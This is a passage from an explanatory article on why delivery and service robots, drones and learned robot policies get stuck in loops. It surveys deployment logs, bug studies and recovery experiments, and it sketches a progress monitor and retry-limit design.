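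According to Lichtenberg, Burk Chun also said that Serve had set its robots to be very cautious at the fast, busy junctions of Los Angeles, and that those settings did not suit Miami Beach, where people drive more slowly. Robots that wait too long at every quiet crossing may delay far more deliveries than encounters with goats do, but people are unlikely to post videos of them waiting.

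## Deployment logs and studies of software bugs

Deployment logs can record the undramatic stoppages that bystanders rarely film. The most detailed logs in this section come from research projects that left robots running indoors for days or weeks and counted every attempt to recover from a failure. Studies of software bugs examine faulty code and its repair. They can often identify the exact cause of a failure, but they can't show how frequently that cause stops a robot in service.

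### Monitored navigation in the STRANDS project

In 2014 and 2015, the European research project STRANDS ran robots in offices and in a care home in Vienna, where they checked fire exits, guided visitors and displayed the daily menu. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four deployments totalling 104 days of operation and 116 km of travel.

The robots drove between points that engineers had placed on a map by hand, for example on either side of a door. A separate program monitored each stretch for failures. When it detected one, it went through a list of recovery behaviours until the robot completed the stretch or the list ran out. The list depended on the type of failure. These are the totals for the two deployments in 2015:

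| Failure | Recovery behaviours, in order | Successful | Unsuccessful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask people nearby for help, by screen and voice; repeat | 177 | 148 | 54% |
| No valid path | Wait and retry; reverse to the last good position; ask for help; repeat the request | 707 | 993 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | Send higher speeds to the motors | 16 | 247 | 6% |

A pressed bumper triggers a hardware cut-off that stops the robot from driving, so it must immediately ask someone to push it. If the planner finds no path, the cause may be an obstacle that has already moved, and clearing the map or waiting may be enough. If neither works, the robot turns a camera backward and backs out the way it came, and it asks for help only if that fails too.

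The table counts recovery attempts, and one stuck robot can account for many of them. Hawes and colleagues classed a recovery as successful unless another failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel. A robot wedged between two chairs might wait, reverse, and then ask for help eight times before somebody moves a chair. The log would then show nine unsuccessful recoveries and one successful one, a success rate of 10 per cent, even though the robot got free.

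A robot can also keep failing after it has tried every recovery on its list. The monitoring program then reports the failure, and the scheduler may send the robot to its next task. The chairs are still in the way, so the robot fails again as soon as it tries to leave, even if the new task is sensible.

The carpet figures look most like a loop, with about 15 failed attempts for each success. The list for this failure had only one entry, so the robot had nothing else to try. But the totals do not show how many of the 247 failures happened in the same spot, and a few long episodes could account for most of them.

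### How much help the robots needed

The STRANDS team measured reliability by "total system lifetime", the time until a failure that the robot could not recover from or until an expert had to step in without being asked. The longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. In 2014, the longest run lasted just over seven days, and crashes or deadlocked programs caused most failures. In 2015, four of the seven runs ended because of hardware or software faults outside the team's components, two because of bugs in the team's software, and one because a decorator switched the robot off.

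A robot can run for 28 days without an engineer and still depend every day on the people around it. A push from an office worker did not end a run, because the robot had requested the help. Each of the 177 successful recoveries after a pressed bumper presumably needed a person. Over the 67.7 km that the robots covered in 2015, that would be about one push every 380 m, not counting the help they received when they found no path.

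The robots also recorded how long they took to cross each stretch of the map and whether they completed it. The route planner then favoured stretches that were quick and usually completed. This record lasts for weeks, unlike an obstacle map that erases a closed barrier after 20 seconds, so the planner can use it to route a robot away from a doorway where it often gets stuck. Hawes and colleagues report that this made the system more robust, but their article does not compare failure rates with and without it.

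### Sixteen days with Sobi

Sobi is a 150 kg guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover. *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a 16-day trial in which the robot patrolled one floor from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on 12 working days and asked people without a face mask to put one on. The robot covered 66.6 km. It was away from its charger for 71.2 hours and moving for 65.4 of them.

| Problem | Action | Times used | Successful |
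|---|---|---|---|
| No path | Wait and retry | 194 | 70.6% |
| No path | Move backwards | 41 | 48.8% |
| No path | Ask a supervisor to steer remotely | 5 | 100% |
| Position lost | Turn slowly on the spot | 76 | 84.2% |
| Position lost | Restart the positioning software and turn again | 12 | 66.6% |
| Position lost | Ask a supervisor to mark the position on the map | 4 | 100% |
| Program not responding properly | Restart the program | 32 | 62.5% |

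The totals for the times Sobi lost its position follow the list exactly. Twelve of the 76 turns failed, and the robot restarted its positioning software 12 times. Four of those restarts failed, and it asked a supervisor four times.

The totals for blocked paths are less consistent. Waiting failed 57 times, but Sobi moved backwards only 41 times. Moving backwards failed 21 times, but Sobi asked for help only five times. Sobi probably started moving again in some cases, met another problem within a minute and returned to the top of the list. The first attempt would then count as a failure even though Sobi did not go on to the next step. Only the order of events in the full log could confirm this.

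Sobi requested help nine times, more often after large changes to the building, such as closed fire doors or many open doors that had been shut when the robot made its map. Supervisors received each request as a message with a link, and answering it usually took less than a minute.

### When Sobi did not ask for help

People also had to step in four times without a request from Sobi. In two of those cases, a software error stopped the command to return to the charger from being sent, and somebody had to act before the battery ran out. Sobi had the wrong goal in these two cases, since charging should have replaced patrolling, and the cause is known. Its monitors checked whether its programs responded and whether regular messages arrived on time, but a single missing command might not trigger either check. A simple rule could have caught the error by alerting a supervisor whenever the battery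 was low and the robot was not on its way to the charger.

The third intervention ended a loop that the recovery system itself had produced. The monitor kept restarting several programs, with ten restarts in less than three minutes. Stuede and colleagues call this a deadlock because the programs could not continue, but the repeated restarts also make it a loop. They had designed the monitor to react to current errors without tracking earlier states. This makes it fast but may also explain why it did not stop after the third or fourth restart. If all ten restarts counted as failures, 20 of the other 22 succeeded, so excluding the loop raises the success rate from 62.5 to 91 per cent.

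The last intervention followed a failed docking attempt. The robot performed an emergency shutdown, and somebody had to switch it on again by hand. The other 27 docking attempts worked, but 28 attempts are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. The true rate could plausibly be well below 1 per cent or as high as 18 per cent.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

STRANDS in 2015 and Sobi covered almost the same distance, but their recovery counts are not directly comparable. The STRANDS robots made 1,700 recovery attempts after failing to find a path, or about 25 per kilometre, while Sobi made 240, or 3.6 per kilometre. A STRANDS robot kept repeating its request for help until it recovered, and each unsuccessful request could add to the total. Sobi's attempts began only after the standard navigation software's own recovery behaviours had failed. Sobi also patrolled one floor that was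 mostly a hallway, whereas the STRANDS robots worked among desks and care home residents.

Even the ranking depends on the unit. Sobi's four unrequested interventions divide its trial into five stretches.

| Project | Average distance per run | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, 2015 (7 runs) | 9.7 km | 214 hours |
| Sobi (5 stretches) | 13.3 km | 57 hours |

Sobi looks more reliable when measured by distance, and STRANDS when measured by time. The times include nights on the charger, when a robot has little opportunity to get stuck, and the STRANDS robots drove far less per day. A combined figure would not accurately describe either project.

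Biswas and Veloso's *The 1,000-km Challenge* (2016), which covers an older project with four indoor robots called CoBots, shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Hawes and colleagues, the CoBots travelled 1,006 km in 1,279.5 hours over three years, in 3,199 separate runs that averaged 23 minutes. An average STRANDS run lasted 58 hours, about 150 times as long. This ratio does not measure relative reliability, because the CoBots could not charge themselves, so even a perfect run would have ended within hours. The CoBot team was also aiming for total distance, not long runs.

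How often robots need human help is also hard to compare. Stuede and colleagues explain that the CoBots asked people to operate lifts because the robots had no arms to press the buttons. These requests were a normal part of the journey, but a rate of "human interventions per kilometre" could include them along with rescues from blocked corridors.

Field data from before these projects often concerned broken hardware. Parasuraman (2015), in *Few common failure cases in mobile robots*, refers readers to Carlson and Murphy's *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (2005) for a detailed analysis of failures in unmanned ground vehicles. As its title indicates, that study is about physical failures. A rate of broken tracks or motors is of little use for estimating how often a working robot pursues the wrong goal, so it belongs in the history of the subject, not in a combined failure rate.

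### What logs show that incident reports cannot

Deployment logs record the hours and kilometres in which nothing went wrong as well as the failures, so researchers can use them to calculate how often robots fail. Incident reports and videos lack the total operating time or distance needed for this.

Logs also record failures that the robot recovered from. Sobi carried out 364 recovery actions during its trial, about 90 for every unrequested intervention, and roughly 258 of them succeeded. A bystander might have seen the robot pause, turn or back up, and had nothing to report. These small failures can be useful warnings. In the 2015 security deployment, the STRANDS robot's successful recoveries clustered near doors and desks, so engineers knew where to move a waypoint or mark an area as off limits before the robot got stuck there permanently.

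However, a loop can go unrecorded if the software does not register a failure. The car park robot's log would contain no recovery attempts, only extra kilometres. Those kilometres would lower its number of failures per kilometre, making it look more reliable the longer it circled. Recovery rates can also hide loops, because if a robot frees itself, drives for 90 seconds and meets the same obstacle again, every recovery can count as a success.

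Distance travelled is more useful when compared with the number of tasks completed. The STRANDS robots completed 4,631 tasks over 44 km in the 2015 security deployment and 865 over 23 km in the care home, or 105 and 37 tasks per kilometre. The tasks were too different for these rates to show which robot worked better. A sudden fall in the rate for one robot doing the same work would be more informative, because it could mean that the robot was moving without getting anything done.

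These trials are now five to twelve years old, and commercial fleets are far larger. Waymo's count of long stops during the San Francisco blackout is more recent, but it doesn't show how often cars get stuck on an ordinary day. A delivery company could make its record comparable from month to month by publishing, per 1,000 deliveries, how many requests remote staff answered, how many times people intervened without a request from the robot, and how many robots somebody had to collect. It would also need to publish the distance driven and keep its definitions the same.

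### What bug studies count

Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024), in *ROBUST*, collected 221 bugs from open-source projects based on ROS, the toolkit that includes Nav2. The projects include software for small wheeled robots, a service robot called Care-O-bot and industrial arms, as well as a link to drone autopilots. At least two researchers classified each bug by its fault (the mistake in the software) and its failure (what went wrong as a result). The team also rebuilt the old software so that others could run it with the bug present.

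Only 15 of the 221 bugs made a program unresponsive, for example through a deadlock or an infinite loop. A program in an infinite loop keeps repeating the same instructions, and the robot may simply stand still or lose a function. In one such bug, users could no longer read or change a drone's settings. A robot can also circle a building when none of its programs is caught in such a loop, so the figure doesn't measure what share of robots drive in circles.

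The 44 bugs that made a whole robot behave incorrectly are more relevant to how robots come to pursue the wrong goal. Some involve changes between modes. For instance, the software for an industrial arm lacked a safety feature, so the arm could resume moving immediately from a paused state. Other bugs made the robot carry out a command in the wrong direction or at the wrong speed.

In *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) examined PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source drone autopilots. They found 569 bugs, classified 168 as specific to drones, and sorted those into eight causes, such as wrong limits, wrong math, and mismatches between software and hardware. In one case, PX4 calculated a target speed but did not check it against the permitted maximum, and the drone flew away. The fix added limits in every direction. In another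 case, developers used a landing detector written for a different type of aircraft, and the drone could not take off.

According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), Garcia and colleagues analysed 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and identified 13 root causes and 20 symptoms, including faults in speed control and in the vehicle's path. Tang and colleagues studied 235 bugs in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, and traced about 26 per cent to planning and control, while 31 per cent concerned the connection to different car models.

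*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) is more relevant to task state. It covers repairs in Apollo and Autoware, including a category for improvements to state management, which is how the software tracks what the vehicle is doing. These repairs appeared most often with problems in stopping and parking (23 cases), obstacle processing (23) and lane positioning (20). These 66 cases are less than 3 per cent of the 2,473 symptoms in the study, but stopping and parking require a car to recognise that one stage of its task has ended.

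These counts depend heavily on the rules for including a bug, and none of them is a failure rate. *Avis* (2021) counted 215 bugs in reports for the same two drone autopilots, compared with Wang and colleagues' 569. *Avis* used reports from 2016 to 2019 and discarded those too vague to reproduce or understand. Wang and colleagues counted only bugs with a closed report, a "bug" label and a repair.

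### A drone that never arrives

*RouthSearch* (2025), which presents a method for finding unsafe flight settings, describes an ArduPilot bug in which a small gap in the code can leave a drone stuck in an endless loop in the air. The bug occurs in the autopilot's "return to launch" mode, in which the drone is supposed to fly home, hover briefly and land.

The drone steers with a controller that has three adjustable numbers, P, I and D:

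correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error

Here the error is the gap between where the drone is and where it should be. The loop then develops as follows:

1. A user sets P to 0.1, I to 0.8 and D to 0.4. Each value is within the range in ArduPilot's documentation.
2. Together the values make the controller unstable, and the drone circles its home position without settling there.
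3. The software measures the distance to home and starts the landing only if that distance is below a set limit.
4. The circle is too wide, so the drone never gets close enough.
5. The code has no instruction for a drone that fails to arrive, so the drone keeps circling and never lands.

A simplified model helps to explain why three acceptable values can be a bad combination. If the correction directly sets the drone's acceleration, the motion settles only if

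P × D > I

With these settings, P × D is 0.04, far below the 0.8 needed. ArduPilot uses several layered controllers, so the formula does not apply to it exactly, but it shows why checking each setting against its own range is not enough.

The same study found a similar gap in ArduPilot's brake mode. With D raised to 0.8, the software kept commanding a speed of zero, but the drone never stopped moving. Brake mode ignores the pilot's control sticks, so the pilot can't use them to intervene.

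It is debatable whether to blame the user's settings or the code. Better settings would stop the circling, but the missing instruction makes the wait endless. *RouthSearch* treats it as a logic bug, and ArduPilot's developers have acknowledged the problem in return mode. Adding only a time limit might not be safe, since a drone with an unstable controller could crash if it tried to land. The drone could first switch to settings known to be stable.

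The cause is well established because the researchers could inspect the code and reproduce the behaviour. Another testing tool missed both bugs in three 48-hour runs because it changed settings one at a time. But the researchers found the bugs through automated testing, so their work does not show that any delivery drone has circled its base for this reason.

### Wrong signs, axes and error codes

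A robot can also head the wrong way because two programs interpret the same number differently. Timperley and colleagues classify 20 bugs as faults in the robot's model of the world, including mix-ups between degrees and radians or between coordinate systems. One drone program reported the drone's position as (x, x, x) instead of (x, y, z) because of a single wrong parameter name. If the drone is at (10, 40, 5), other programs receive (10, 10, 10), and a planner that relies on those coordinates will correct an error that does not exist.

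In another fault, software for the Kobuki, a small wheeled base, converted a decimal number into a whole number during a repeated calculation. The lost precision made the robot move in the opposite direction in special cases. A bystander who saw such a robot drive away from its goal and then turn back could easily blame the route planner, even though every route was correct.

Parasuraman describes a related failure in a robot at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. A joystick failed abruptly, possibly because its battery was low, and sent an error value. That value was also the command for the motors to reverse, so the robot moved in the opposite direction to the one its operator intended. Engineers can prevent this by choosing an error code that can never be a valid command and programming the robot to stop when it receives that code.

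These faults are often easy to repair once found. More than half of the repairs in *ROBUST* changed 12 lines or fewer. Finding them is harder, because a mistake in one program may cause strange movement only after several other programs have used its output. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) focuses on bugs that arise between programs, or between the software and the robot's hardware and surroundings.

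### Testing since these studies

ROS has since been changed to prevent some configuration errors. In the older version, a misspelled setting could make a program use a default value without warning. ROS 2 requires programs to declare their settings, and developers can specify the type and range of each one. These checks catch a misspelled name or a value outside its range, but not three permitted values that cause instability together, as in the ArduPilot bug.

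*ROBUST* includes 156 repaired bugs that appeared when the software started or ran, and only 15 of them came with a test. Without one, a later change can bring the same fault back unnoticed. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a collection of problems from robot software projects, explains that timing, hardware and programs running at the same time all affect a robot's behaviour, and that engineers still rely heavily on field trials. *RoboBugBench* (2026) and *RoboDx* (2026) address automated repair. A repair tool needs a reliable way to check whether the robot now behaves correctly. For the ArduPilot bug, that check would have to follow the flight until the drone lands, because a few seconds of circling near home can look like a normal approach.

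## Experiments with learned robot control and with ways out of a loop

In the ArduPilot bug, researchers could identify the missing instruction. This is harder with newer robots, because part of their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In one design, a language model chooses the robot's next step. In another, a learned policy turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. Some systems combine the two, with the language model sending instructions to the policy. Most of the evidence on how these robots get stuck comes from laboratories and simulators, where researchers can replay the same situation and change one thing at a time.

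### How a language model can repeat a step

A language model generates a likely continuation of its input. To control a robot with one, engineers write a program that gives the model the task, the available actions, the latest camera image and a record of what has happened. The model produces an action, such as "drive to the dock". The program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

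This record can cause repetition in two ways. If it is too short, old failures drop out and the model may propose something that has already failed, much as the car park robot returned to a barrier that was no longer on its map. A longer record helps with this, but it may consist mostly of the same action and result repeated. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so after nine lines of "dock: failed", a tenth docking attempt may be the most likely next line.

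The second mechanism is plausible but needs a direct test. An engineer could put the same model in the same situation with the full record, with a one-line summary ("docking has failed nine times"), and with no record, and compare how often it chooses to dock again.

### Butter-Bench and the failed docking

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) tested how well language models can run a robot in everyday surroundings, using a vacuum-like machine on errands such as delivering butter. In many current robots, a learned policy handles the detailed movements, but Butter-Bench leaves it out and tests the language model alone. The best models scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. The models struggled most with planning multi-step routes and with social understanding. Extra training in reasoning about the physical world did not raise their scores.

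In one run, the robot failed to dock and its battery ran low. These were ordinary events, but the model produced a long, dramatic text. The robot had the right goal, because it needed to charge, although repeated docking attempts without progress would be a loop. The text does not explain why docking failed. To find out, an engineer would need the drive commands, the position estimate and the signal from the dock.

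The text is not evidence of distress either. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that lose power or break down. A record full of failed attempts and falling battery readings may make such a story a likely continuation. The text can still affect what the robot does, because it becomes part of the record and so of the model's next input. To check for such an effect, an engineer could compare the commands from before and after the text turned dramatic. If the model kept sending the same docking command at the same intervals, the text did not change the robot's behaviour.

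The scores describe the models of October 2025. Experiments with 2026 models use other robots and tasks, so they do not show whether the 40 per cent figure has changed. One of them, *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested a learned policy on a simulated robot arm in 100 trials. The policy succeeded in 15 per cent of them by itself and in 42 per cent when the language model GPT-5.5 planned its steps.

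### How a learned policy can repeat a movement

The policies in these experiments learn from recordings of successful tasks, often made while a person steered the robot. A policy takes in the current camera images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "put the pot on the stove". It outputs a short series of movements, typically five to twelve steps. The software then takes new images and runs the policy again.

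Such a policy may have no record of earlier attempts. If the gripper closes just beside a pot and opens again, the new image looks almost like the one before, so the policy produces almost the same movement. Chen and colleagues show a simulated arm that approached a coffee pot with its gripper at a bad angle and kept trying and failing to grasp it. In another run, the arm stayed in a position from which it could not turn a stove knob.

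More attempts help only if they differ from one another. Suppose a grasp succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. But if the policy always grasps at the same angle, and that angle works for 30 per cent of pots and never for the rest, ten attempts succeed no more often than one. Real policies fall between these two cases, because many of them start each calculation from random noise, which varies their movements slightly.

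A learned policy can also move to the next step too soon. In tests with a real arm, Chen and colleagues saw a policy fail twice to grasp an object and then make the placing movement with an empty gripper. The policy was pursuing the wrong goal, since the robot had nothing to place. This is possibly because recordings of successful attempts nearly always show placing after grasping, so the policy has few examples of what to do after a miss.

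### What goes wrong between the steps

A robot that moves around has to combine many such skills. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated kitchen robot. A language model, Kimi K3, gave short instructions to a learned policy that controlled the robot. The policy completed 80 per cent of single tasks, but on 20 longer tasks of 2 to 15 steps, the robot completed only 19 of 100 runs.

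Some of this drop is expected, because every step in a task has to succeed. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the robot gets one attempt at each, a task with H steps succeeds with probability 0.8ᴴ, which averages 41 per cent over the 20 tasks. The robot did much worse than that even though its planner could order retries, so something was also going wrong between the steps.

For each of the 81 failed runs, the researchers looked for the earliest error that the robot never corrected. If the gripper missed a cup and the robot later made the placing motion with nothing in its grip, the failure counted as a missed grasp. A language model proposed the labels, and people checked them against the recordings. In a sample of 30 runs, three reviewers working independently all agreed on 26.

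Planning errors accounted for 21 per cent of the failures, for example when the planner chose the wrong object or failed to track which steps were finished. Navigation errors accounted for another 26 per cent, often because the robot reached the right counter but stopped where its arm could not perform the task. The remaining 53 per cent were errors in handling objects.

Wang and colleagues then added four components in turn, leaving the policy unchanged and starting every version from the same 100 situations.

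| Component added | Success rate afterwards | Runs gained | Runs lost | Most common earlier failure among the runs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step plan drawn from a video of a similar task | 25% | 8 | 2 | Planning (5 of 8) |
| Searchable memory of earlier camera images | 29% | 7 | 3 | Planning (4 of 7) |
| Check and correction of where the robot stands | 40% | 15 | 4 | Navigation and standing position (11 of 15) |
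| Correction of the gripper's position | 47% | 10 | 3 | Handling objects (9 of 10) |

Only the change in standing position had an effect too large to explain by chance when the components were added in this order. Together, the components raised the success rate from 18 to 49 per cent in scenes that the researchers had not used during development.

The standing check makes a useful change between attempts. It measures the robot's distance to the target. If the target is within 0.75 m, the robot may reach for it. Between 0.75 m and 1 m, the robot first shifts its base by up to 25 cm, and beyond 1 m it plans a route to a better spot. Without the check, a robot that stands too far away can repeat the same grasp for as long as the planner allows. Removing only this check from the full system lowered the success rate from 47 to 36 per cent.

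Failures in handling objects rose from 43 to 47 as the system improved, because twelve runs that had previously failed in planning or navigation now got far enough to fail at a grasp or a placement.

The same study offers some evidence on whether a long record can hurt performance. The planner succeeded in 35 per cent of runs when it received 32 earlier images at every turn, and in 45 per cent when it retrieved the 32 most relevant images only as needed. With no image memory, it succeeded in 41 per cent, so the constant supply of images may have been worse than nothing, although a gap of six runs could be chance. The evidence is indirect because the record held ordinary images rather than lists of failed attempts, and the researchers measured success rather than repetition. Still, the result gives engineers a reason to select what goes into the record instead of including everything.

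### Using disagreement as an alarm

A robot needs to detect that something is wrong before it can change its approach. Chen and colleagues run the learned policy twice on the same images, with different random noise each time, and compare the two proposed movements. Similar proposals mean that the policy is stable in that situation, but if they differ by more than a threshold at two decisions in a row, an alarm goes off. The threshold is set so that the difference stays below it for 95 per cent of decisions on the training data.

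After an alarm, RESETTLE searches recordings of successful runs of the same task for the image most like the current one. It moves the arm one small step towards the position in that recording, adjusts for differences in the scene, and returns control to the policy.

The researchers tested a policy called QwenPI in simulated scenes, changing one feature at a time, such as the lighting or the layout. Depending on the change, the alarm went off in 78 to 100 per cent of failed runs and in 9 to 43 per cent of successful ones. It missed more failures with other policies. With SmolVLA, it detected only 24 per cent of failed runs and gave false alarms in 8 per cent of successful ones. A different signal, how far the current image was from anything in the training recordings, barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

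These rates per run probably overstate how well the alarm detects failures. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one can continue to the step limit and so has more chances to set off the alarm. An alarm that went off at random in 1 per cent of decisions would go off at least once in 18 per cent of runs with 20 decisions and 45 per cent of runs with 60. Run length cannot fully explain the difference between failed and successful runs, because large disagreements were also more common among the individual decisions of failed runs. A fairer test would compare runs up to the same point in time and report how long before the failure each alarm came.

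With recovery switched on, the overall success rate rose from 80.2 to 84.6 per cent for QwenPI, from 70.0 to 73.7 per cent for a second policy and from 49.3 to 58.0 per cent for a third. On a real arm, QwenPI completed 53 of 60 short tasks with recovery and 46 of 60 without it. The gains were largest when the arm started from an unfamiliar position, where an obvious remedy is to move it towards a familiar one.

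The researchers also tried other thresholds, and the results show the price of an alarm that is too sensitive or not sensitive enough:

| Alarm threshold (percentile of training data) | Success overall | Success with unfamiliar starting position | Success with noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 80.2% | 61.0% | 86.2% |
| 85th | 83.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| 90th | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
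| 95th | 84.6% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| 99th | 83.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |

A sensitive alarm helped when the arm started in the wrong place, because early corrections were useful. When the images were noisy, the robot did worse with a sensitive alarm than with no recovery, probably because the alarm interrupted movements that would have succeeded. No single threshold was best for both conditions.

### Silent failures and corrections that do not help

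Disagreement between the two proposals shows that a choice is unstable, but a stable choice can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe seven failed runs in which the monitor raised no alarm because the two proposals agreed each time. In one, the arm put the butter outside the basket; in another, a bowl got caught against a drawer while the arm carried on; in a third, the arm picked up the wrong object. The monitor would likewise miss a robot that consistently repeats the same useless movement.

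Seven other runs failed even though the alarm went off. In one, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, but the correction came only after the arm had moved on. In another, the gripper picked up two objects at once, and small adjustments could not separate them. In a third, the arm headed for a wine bottle instead of opening a drawer as instructed, and moving it closer to a position from a successful recording did not restore the right goal. In two further runs, the robot ran out of permitted steps before finishing.

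The method also shares a weakness with the older ROS navigation program. The alarm's short history resets after each correction, as that program's list of recoveries did. Runs with at least one correction averaged 18 corrections. An arm in the wrong position may need many small steps, but a policy that undoes each correction could produce the same count. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using a slower, more thorough planner after repeated failed corrections or a lasting lack of progress.

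According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Sentinel, an earlier detector from 2024, checked whether a policy's actions were consistent over time and also used a model that interprets images and text to monitor progress. Monitoring progress this way is slower, but it could detect the butter beside the basket, which comparing two proposals cannot.

### Looking for an earlier mistake

Sometimes a robot detects a failure long after the error that caused it. For example, a robot without arms asks someone in a mail room to load packages A and B, and the person confirms that both are on board. At the second address, the recipient reports that B is missing. Asking the recipient to look again won't help if B never left the mail room.

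Hammond, Biswas and Guha (2019), in *Automatic Failure Recovery for End-User Programs on Service Mobile Robots*, built a system that works backwards from a failure to calculate which earlier step probably went wrong. It relies on an expert to specify what each action requires, what it should achieve and how likely it is to fail.

Let a be the chance that the person in the mail room confirmed package B without loading it, and b the chance that somebody at the first address took it by mistake. If B is missing, the probability that it was never loaded is

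a / (a + (1 − a) × b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.02, this is 85 per cent, and the robot should go back to the mail room. If the two values are swapped, it is 17 per cent, so B is probably at the first address. The robot cannot undo that by itself, so it stops and reports the likely cause.

When the robot does go back, it repeats only the steps it needs. In one test, this took 4 minutes 33 seconds, while restarting the whole delivery took 7 minutes 1 second. With three packages, it saved only 46 seconds. The method also avoids visiting a recipient who already has a package. However, it depends on the expert's estimates, and wrong values for a and b could send the robot to the wrong place. If the mail room again confirmed a package it had not loaded, the robot could repeat the whole trip, so even a robot that correctly infers the cause needs a retry limit.

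### A step that the sensors miss

A robot can also get stuck against something that does not appear on its map. Doi, Hosoi and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Recovery Method for Immobilized Mobile Robot*, tested an outdoor robot on a low step that its obstacle sensor could not detect. Because the step was missing from the map, replanning alone would have kept sending the robot into it. They added a method that detects when the robot is immobilised and gets it moving again.

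The robot later completed a 2 km course in the Tsukuba Challenge 2024, a Japanese trial for robots in public places, including signalled road crossings. This is encouraging because the course was outdoors in a real city, but finishing one course doesn't show how often the robot got stuck or how many of its escapes worked. After an escape, the robot also needs to record the obstacle on its map. If it backs off the step but the map still shows open ground there, the planner may choose the same route again.

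### One button for bystanders

People can detect some errors that a robot cannot, such as a misheard order. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026), customers in a simulated restaurant had a tablet with a single button. Pressing it told the robot only that something had failed. A language model then received the order and the robot's actions so far, inferred what had probably gone wrong and chose a new action.

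The robot served 21 of 38 orders correctly (55 per cent) without the button and 43 of 50 (86 per cent) with it. Eight of the 43 successes followed a press, so the presses added 16 percentage points, about half of the difference. The other 35 successes, 70 per cent of the 50 orders, came without any correction. The two conditions had different participants, which may explain part of the gap between 55 and 70 per cent, and some of it may be chance.

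Users pressed the button eight times, and the robot recovered eight orders. If each press was for a different order, every press worked, and nobody pressed the button during the seven orders that failed. Terashima and colleagues confirm that some users did not notice the robot's mistake, even though they were watching it closely at an event, so detecting the failure was harder than correcting it.

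The list of past actions was useful here because it came with the information that the latest result was wrong. A robot that delivers the wrong drink and only records another "succeeded" has no information that would lead it to act differently.

### A progress monitor that a loop cannot fool

These experiments, together with the loops in navigation software, suggest a simple design with four parts: a progress monitor outside the planner, a retry limit that small movements cannot reset, a different strategy after each failure, and a safe stop with a call for help. No experiment described here tested all four together, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

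The monitor stores the shortest remaining distance to the goal that the robot has reached on its trip. A new minimum counts as progress only if it is at least 5 m shorter than the last one. If 90 seconds pass without progress, the monitor raises an alarm. Driving back and forth over the same stretch therefore does not prevent the alarm.

In the car park example, the two exits are 120 m apart, and the robot drives at 2 m/s. Suppose the goal is 200 m beyond either exit. The robot sets a record of 200 m at exit A, where it detects the closed barrier. It then returns to A every 40 seconds but never gets below 200 m, so the alarm goes off after 90 seconds, shortly after the robot reaches the barrier for the third time. A robot that drives on to exit B reaches it after 60 seconds and sets a new record 2.5 seconds later, without an alarm.

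A 30-second limit would interrupt this correct detour, while a ten-minute limit would allow 15 laps. Longer detours need more time, so the monitor can extend the limit when the robot finds a passage blocked. It must do this only once for each passage, because otherwise every return to the barrier would give the robot time for another lap.

The monitor also needs a signal that does not depend on the map. If the position estimate is wrong, the remaining distance will be wrong too, and the robot may appear to make progress while it stands against a wall. A timer for the whole task is a crude but independent check. If a delivery normally takes 12 minutes, the robot could call for help after 25, even if the map shows progress.

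For tasks such as grasping, the monitor should check the step's intended result, such as whether the gripper is holding something, rather than distance. Wang and colleagues told their planner that a closed gripper does not prove a successful grasp. A weight or force reading would be better evidence.

### How many attempts to allow

The failure count should belong to the obstacle and the task, and it should survive a new plan, a short movement or a repeated order from dispatch. It can return to zero when the robot has passed the obstacle and set a new distance record. After each failure, the robot changes something that might matter:

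1. It waits ten seconds and takes new sensor readings.
2. It backs up and approaches from a different angle.
3. It marks the passage as blocked for the rest of the trip and tries another route.
4. It moves out of people's way if it can, stops and calls for help.

A robot's call for help should include recent images and a list of what it has tried, so the helper does not order the same action again. A robot with a falling battery should call while it still has enough charge to move aside and keep its radio on.

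To compare different limits, suppose 80 per cent of blockages are temporary, and each attempt to get past one of these succeeds half the time. The other 20 per cent never clear without help. Each attempt takes 30 seconds.

| Attempts allowed | Blockages solved without help | Calls per 100 blockages | Share of calls that really needed help | Delay before a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60 | 33% | 0.5 minutes |
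| 2 | 60% | 40 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 3 | 70% | 30 | 67% | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 77.5% | 22.5 | 89% | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 79.9% | 20.1 | nearly 100% | 5 minutes |

If the robot is limited to one attempt before it calls for help, it makes many unnecessary calls. A limit of ten attempts prevents hardly any more calls than a limit of five, but the robot blocks the pavement for twice as long when it really is stuck. Each failure also makes it more likely that the blockage is permanent, so another attempt is less worthwhile.

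The best limit depends on the cost of a call. Another attempt is worthwhile if

chance that it works × cost of a call > cost of the attempt

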